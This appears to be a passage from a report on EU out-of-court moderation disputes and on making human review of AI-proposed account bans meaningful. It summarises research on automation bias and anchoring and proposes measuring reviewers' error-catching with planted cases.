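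Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, gave two main reasons for defaults in an interview with Jahangir (2025), *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Some platforms cannot find the content, and some refuse to share it, for example because they think the dispute is outside the Centre's remit. A default is therefore evidence of poor cooperation or record-keeping, not of an error in the original decision.

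YouTube sent no content during the period the first report covers, and the Centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. Hughes called this misleading and said the other platforms had signed data-sharing agreements much faster. YouTube has since signed an agreement and sent its first content.

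### What the reviewed cases cover

The 59% combines three very different kinds of dispute.

| Dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left harmful content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of these decisions concern posts that platforms left up, partly because the Centre can open such a post through the user's link if the platform sends nothing, but cannot do so once the platform has removed it. About half of the decisions (1,433) concern reports of hate speech that the platform had rejected. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68% of them.

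Such organisations know the rules and look for recurring failures, so their cases are not a random sample of what platforms leave up. Their success is good evidence that platforms reject many well-founded reports, but it provides very little evidence about how often platforms wrongly ban people.

The 35% is the most relevant figure for bans, but also the least reliable. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts were eligible, but the Centre reviewed less than 3% of them because platforms rarely supplied the content. If platforms tend to send the content when they expect to win, the true share of unjustified bans among these disputes is higher than 35%. It could be lower if the missing content mostly came from persistent violators whose data the platforms had deleted. The Centre also asks only for the last post that led to the suspension. If the Saturday post was the player's fifth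 violation, the other four might justify the ban or might be mistakes too.

People also have to know they can complain to an outside body. Hughes thinks the biggest single reason platforms differ in their number of disputes is how clearly they tell users about this right. A platform that hides the information may therefore receive fewer disputes than one that makes more mistakes but links to the Centre in every refusal.

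In these disputes the Centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. Its decisions are not binding, so a platform may change nothing even if the user wins. The Centre told platforms the outcome of more than 1,000 cases from the three organisations, and knows of only a handful in which the platform acted on its decision. Google's own report lists 66 out-of-court decisions that went fully or partly against it on the merits in the first half of 2025, including all 12 about YouTube, and Google implemented none of the 66.

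## When human review makes a difference

Appeals Centre Europe could not judge most disputes about suspended accounts because platforms did not send it the content. A platform's own moderator can find it almost as hard to judge a case. For example, she might see only the photograph, the caption "You are finished on Saturday" and a label reading "threat", and have 20 seconds to confirm a ban. She takes part in the decision but has little chance of changing it.

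### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically reach a different decision from the machine's and carry it out. That requires six things, and a platform can record each one.

| The reviewer has | In the Saturday case | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| The content and its context | The post, the replies, earlier messages and the team sheet | Which of these she opened |
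| Time | Enough to look up the fixture | Time between opening and deciding |
| Training | Practice in telling threats from rough jokes | Results on cases with known answers |
| The language | Knowledge of how local players use "finished" | Her languages and the language of the post |
| Authority to disagree | Power to restore the account herself | How many of her rejections took effect |
| No penalty for disagreeing | No lower rating for rejecting a ban | Ratings compared with rejection rates |

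A reviewer who lacks these things can do little except approve the machine's recommendation. The player cannot tell whether the reviewer was able to do more than that, because the platform can truthfully say either way that a person confirmed the ban.

The most useful record is a judgment the reviewer entered before the proposal appeared. A written reason also helps if it contains a fact not in the proposal, such as the kick-off time. A reason written by software is much less useful, because a reviewer can accept a fluent draft without checking anything. Kath and colleagues describe LLMs that draft the explanation of a moderation decision.

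Time records can show that a reviewer approved a ban in two seconds, but a normal review time is little evidence that the reviewer judged correctly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with errors that the researchers had planted. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether it was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

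### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by banning a player as a threat even though the replies show everyone was joking. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a veiled threat further down the thread.

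Anchoring is the tendency to stay near the first value one sees. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − own first judgment) / (advice − own first judgment).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a moderator would rate the Saturday post 2 for severity, sees the machine's suggested rating of 4, and settles on 3, the weight is 0.5. Moving halfway can be sensible if the adviser is independent and about as reliable as the moderator. Here it produces a bad answer because a 3 fits neither reading of the post.

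Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Their estimates improved on average with the AI, but in about 7% of assessments they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice. The AI's estimate also influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more. They did not abandon correct judgments more often, but when they abandoned one, their final estimate was further from the truth.

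### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

The most relevant experiment on professional moderators is fairly reassuring. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third showed the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had the offending words highlighted and labelled. In each group, 10% of the posts were harmless and another 10% were violations for which any explanation shown was wrong.

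Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. Quoting the rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of help changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts and those with wrong explanations. The moderators knew the researchers were timing them, and their instructions were to judge the post, not the explanation, so they may have been more careful than on an ordinary shift.

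Radiologists did much worse in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms, and 12 of the 40 cases carried a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

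The difficulty of checking the advice may explain much of the contrast. A moderator can read a hateful sentence in seconds and see whether the highlighted words really are an insult, but a radiologist has no similarly quick way to check advice about a mammogram. The Saturday post is more like the mammogram, because the moderator can't tell what it means from what is on the screen. Moderators are therefore likely to depend most on the label in cases where the machine also lacks the facts needed to judge the post.

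Other studies disagree about how far expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the advice. However, *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which content moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions. The radiologists also show that experts can follow wrong advice in their own field.

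Average accuracy can hide the problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, including factual claims and possibly unsafe actions by AI systems. Three raters voted on each item. Their votes were right on 62.5% of the items without help, 61.7% with one kind of AI assistance and 64.5% with another, so on average the help seemed to make little difference.

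But on items the AI model got wrong, reviewers' accuracy fell from about 36% without help to about 21% with either kind of assistance, while it rose on items the model got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove the assistance caused the change. If it did, the assistance made reviewers worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is what a platform needs them to do.

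People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, then saw advice and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A moderator who distrusts every proposal would protect the player who was joking, but might also let a stalker keep his account.

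### Designs that could help

Some ways of arranging a review have experimental support, though rarely from moderators who decide on bans.

| Design | Tested so far | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges before seeing the label | On the public and on cadets, among others | For account bans |
| Arguments for and against, instead of one label | On ordinary people reporting illegal posts | For professional moderators |
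| Hidden severity proposal | Only indirectly, by hiding AI verdicts from fact-checkers | For reported posts |
| Two reviewers for each ban | Only indirectly, with groups of raters | For account bans |
| Planted wrong proposals | As a way to measure errors | As a routine that keeps moderators alert |

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The moderator could enter "joke", "threat" or "cannot tell" for the Saturday post before seeing the machine's label. If the two differ, she has to look again or pass the case on. This takes longer than confirming a label, so it makes more sense for bans than for spam. It reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the pathologists had given their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's.

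*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing people arguments from an AI. The 450 participants, all in Germany, had to find two illegal posts in a feed and choose the law each one broke. One group saw a single highlighted suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. For each participant with AI help, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

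When the advice was wrong, 46% of people given a single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those shown arguments on both sides. The gap was largest when the wrong law closely resembled the right one. A moderation model might make a similar mistake by confusing a threat with bullying. When the advice was right, the two groups did about equally well (86.7% and 82.0%), but the group shown arguments took about half a minute longer.

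Better labels did not lead to milder sanctions. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of participants who saw arguments and 82% of those who saw a single suggestion chose a severe measure. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that weighing arguments makes people more lenient.

Listing alternatives alone seems to help less. In one of the tests by Shi and colleagues, raters saw up to three answers in random order. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters chose the right one only 11% to 16% of the time on two of the datasets. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that showing people two answers helped when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Arguments against each option may make the difference, although the tasks also differed.

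Another approach is to show the reviewer what an earlier decision missed. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a model to point out such details and report that it improved people's decisions in a content moderation experiment. For the Saturday post, such a model could display "both accounts follow the same club" and leave out the word "threat".

The platform needs the AI's proposed severity level to order the queue, but the moderator does not need to see it. The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people checking facts relied too much on an AI when they saw its full output. When they saw only the evidence it had found, they did about as well on the AI's mistakes as people without help. Moderators could still infer the hidden level if the most severe cases always came first, so the platform could shuffle cases that are equally urgent.

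Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of mistaken bans, and a ban needs approval from both. If their errors are independent, only 1% of mistaken bans get through. If they make the same errors because they saw the same label, 10% still do.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, show how strongly a shared AI suggestion can push people toward the same answer. In their study, 410 online workers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes, and a tag counted only if at least three of five workers chose it. The group's tags matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when workers did not see them and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented them. Seeing the suggestions did not make workers faster.

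A second reviewer should therefore see neither the machine's label nor the first reviewer's decision. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* mentions an experiment in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether people thought it came from an AI or a person. Requiring two people did not stop Meta from adding the Colombian police cartoon to its image bank.

### A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time

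If a reviewer approves 990 of the 1,000 bans a model proposes, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the model is excellent and she checked its proposals carefully, or the model is much worse and she hardly checked them.

| | Careful reviewer, excellent model | Inattentive reviewer, weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Proposals she rejects | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong proposals she rejects | 10 | 1 |
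| Wrongful bans that go through | 0 | 99 |
| Agreement with the model | 99% | 99% |

The inattentive reviewer rejects one case in a hundred more or less at random, so about one of her ten rejections prevents a wrongful ban, and the other nine let violators stay.

The general formula is

agreement = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *d*),

where *q* is the share of proposals that are right, *h* is the share of right proposals she approves, and *d* is the share of wrong proposals she rejects. One agreement figure cannot reveal three unknowns. Researchers run into the same difficulty. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. Agreement was 58.9% without explanations of the AI's fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference within chance. Even a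 large drop would not have shown that people were catching more of its errors.

The platform can measure *d* directly with planted cases. It takes 50 closed cases in which it knows a ban would be wrong, attaches a proposal to ban to each, and mixes them into the reviewer's queue. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will reject about 45. The inattentive reviewer, who rejects 1% of everything, has a 91% chance of rejecting none or only one. The platform also has to plant some correct proposals to measure *h*, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

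With both measures, the platform can also work out how good the model is:

*q* = (agreement − (1 − *d*)) / (*h* − (1 − *d*)).

If a reviewer agrees with 99% of the model's proposals, rejects 80% of the planted wrong ones and approves 99.5% of the planted right ones, about 99.4% of the model's proposals are right. For the inattentive reviewer, *h* and 1 − *d* are both 0.99, so the formula divides zero by zero. She would agree with 99% of any model's proposals, so her approval is no evidence that the model works.

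The planted errors need to be as hard to catch as real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules of the task. If a platform plants only holiday photographs labelled "terrorism", its reviewers will look much better at catching errors than they are. A better test would use a real ban that the platform reversed after someone sent in a team sheet, and would put the team sheet where the reviewer could find it.

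### Workload and staff cuts

People are less likely to correct a machine when doing so takes more effort. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections than the other half and missed more errors, although they also rejected fewer correct figures. A moderation screen that lets a reviewer confirm a ban with one click but requires three sentences to reject it could have a similar effect. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove this incentive to confirm. In the same study, a small bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors.

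*Power Echoes* notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. Published figures give little idea of the workload behind a particular ban. For instance, Meta's count of reviewers by language does not show how many cases each person handles or how much time they have.

By March 2026, Meta was planning to use fewer outside moderators as LLMs took over more of their work. This could give the remaining staff more time for difficult cases, but only if Meta cuts jobs more slowly than the workload shrinks.

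Suppose a queue has 500 easy cases that need 10 seconds each and 500 hard ones that need a minute each. Reviewing them all takes 35,000 seconds. If AI takes over the easy cases and the platform halves its reviewers' hours, 17,500 seconds remain for the 500 hard cases, or 35 seconds each. Reviewers then have little more than half the time each case needs, even though their caseload and hours were cut by the same proportion.

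### Can poor review be worse than none?

Critics of human review can argue that a careless check does harm. A user who hears that a person confirmed the ban may give up, and a regulator may consider the requirement for human supervision met. A platform that used its reviewers' approvals to measure its model would also overestimate the model's accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same tags scored 0.47 when compared with tags from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when compared with tags from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

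Weak human review can leave innocent users worse off if it leads a platform to loosen the model's threshold for proposing bans. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 wrongful bans and reviewers reject 20% of them. If the rest of the system stays the same, 200 innocent users keep their accounts because of the review. But a platform that trusts its reviewers may let the model propose bans on weaker evidence. If the model then proposes 1,500 wrongful bans and reviewers still reject 20%, 1,200 innocent users lose their accounts, compared with 1,000 under the stricter threshold with no review. In this example, reviewers have to catch more than a third of the wrongful bans before innocent users are better off.

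The objection is therefore strongest against a platform that does not know its reviewers' catch rate. The platform could measure that rate with planted cases and publish it next to the number of bans that people confirmed. If the rate is low, giving reviewers more time or hiding the label may raise it, and the platform can test this by planting more cases.
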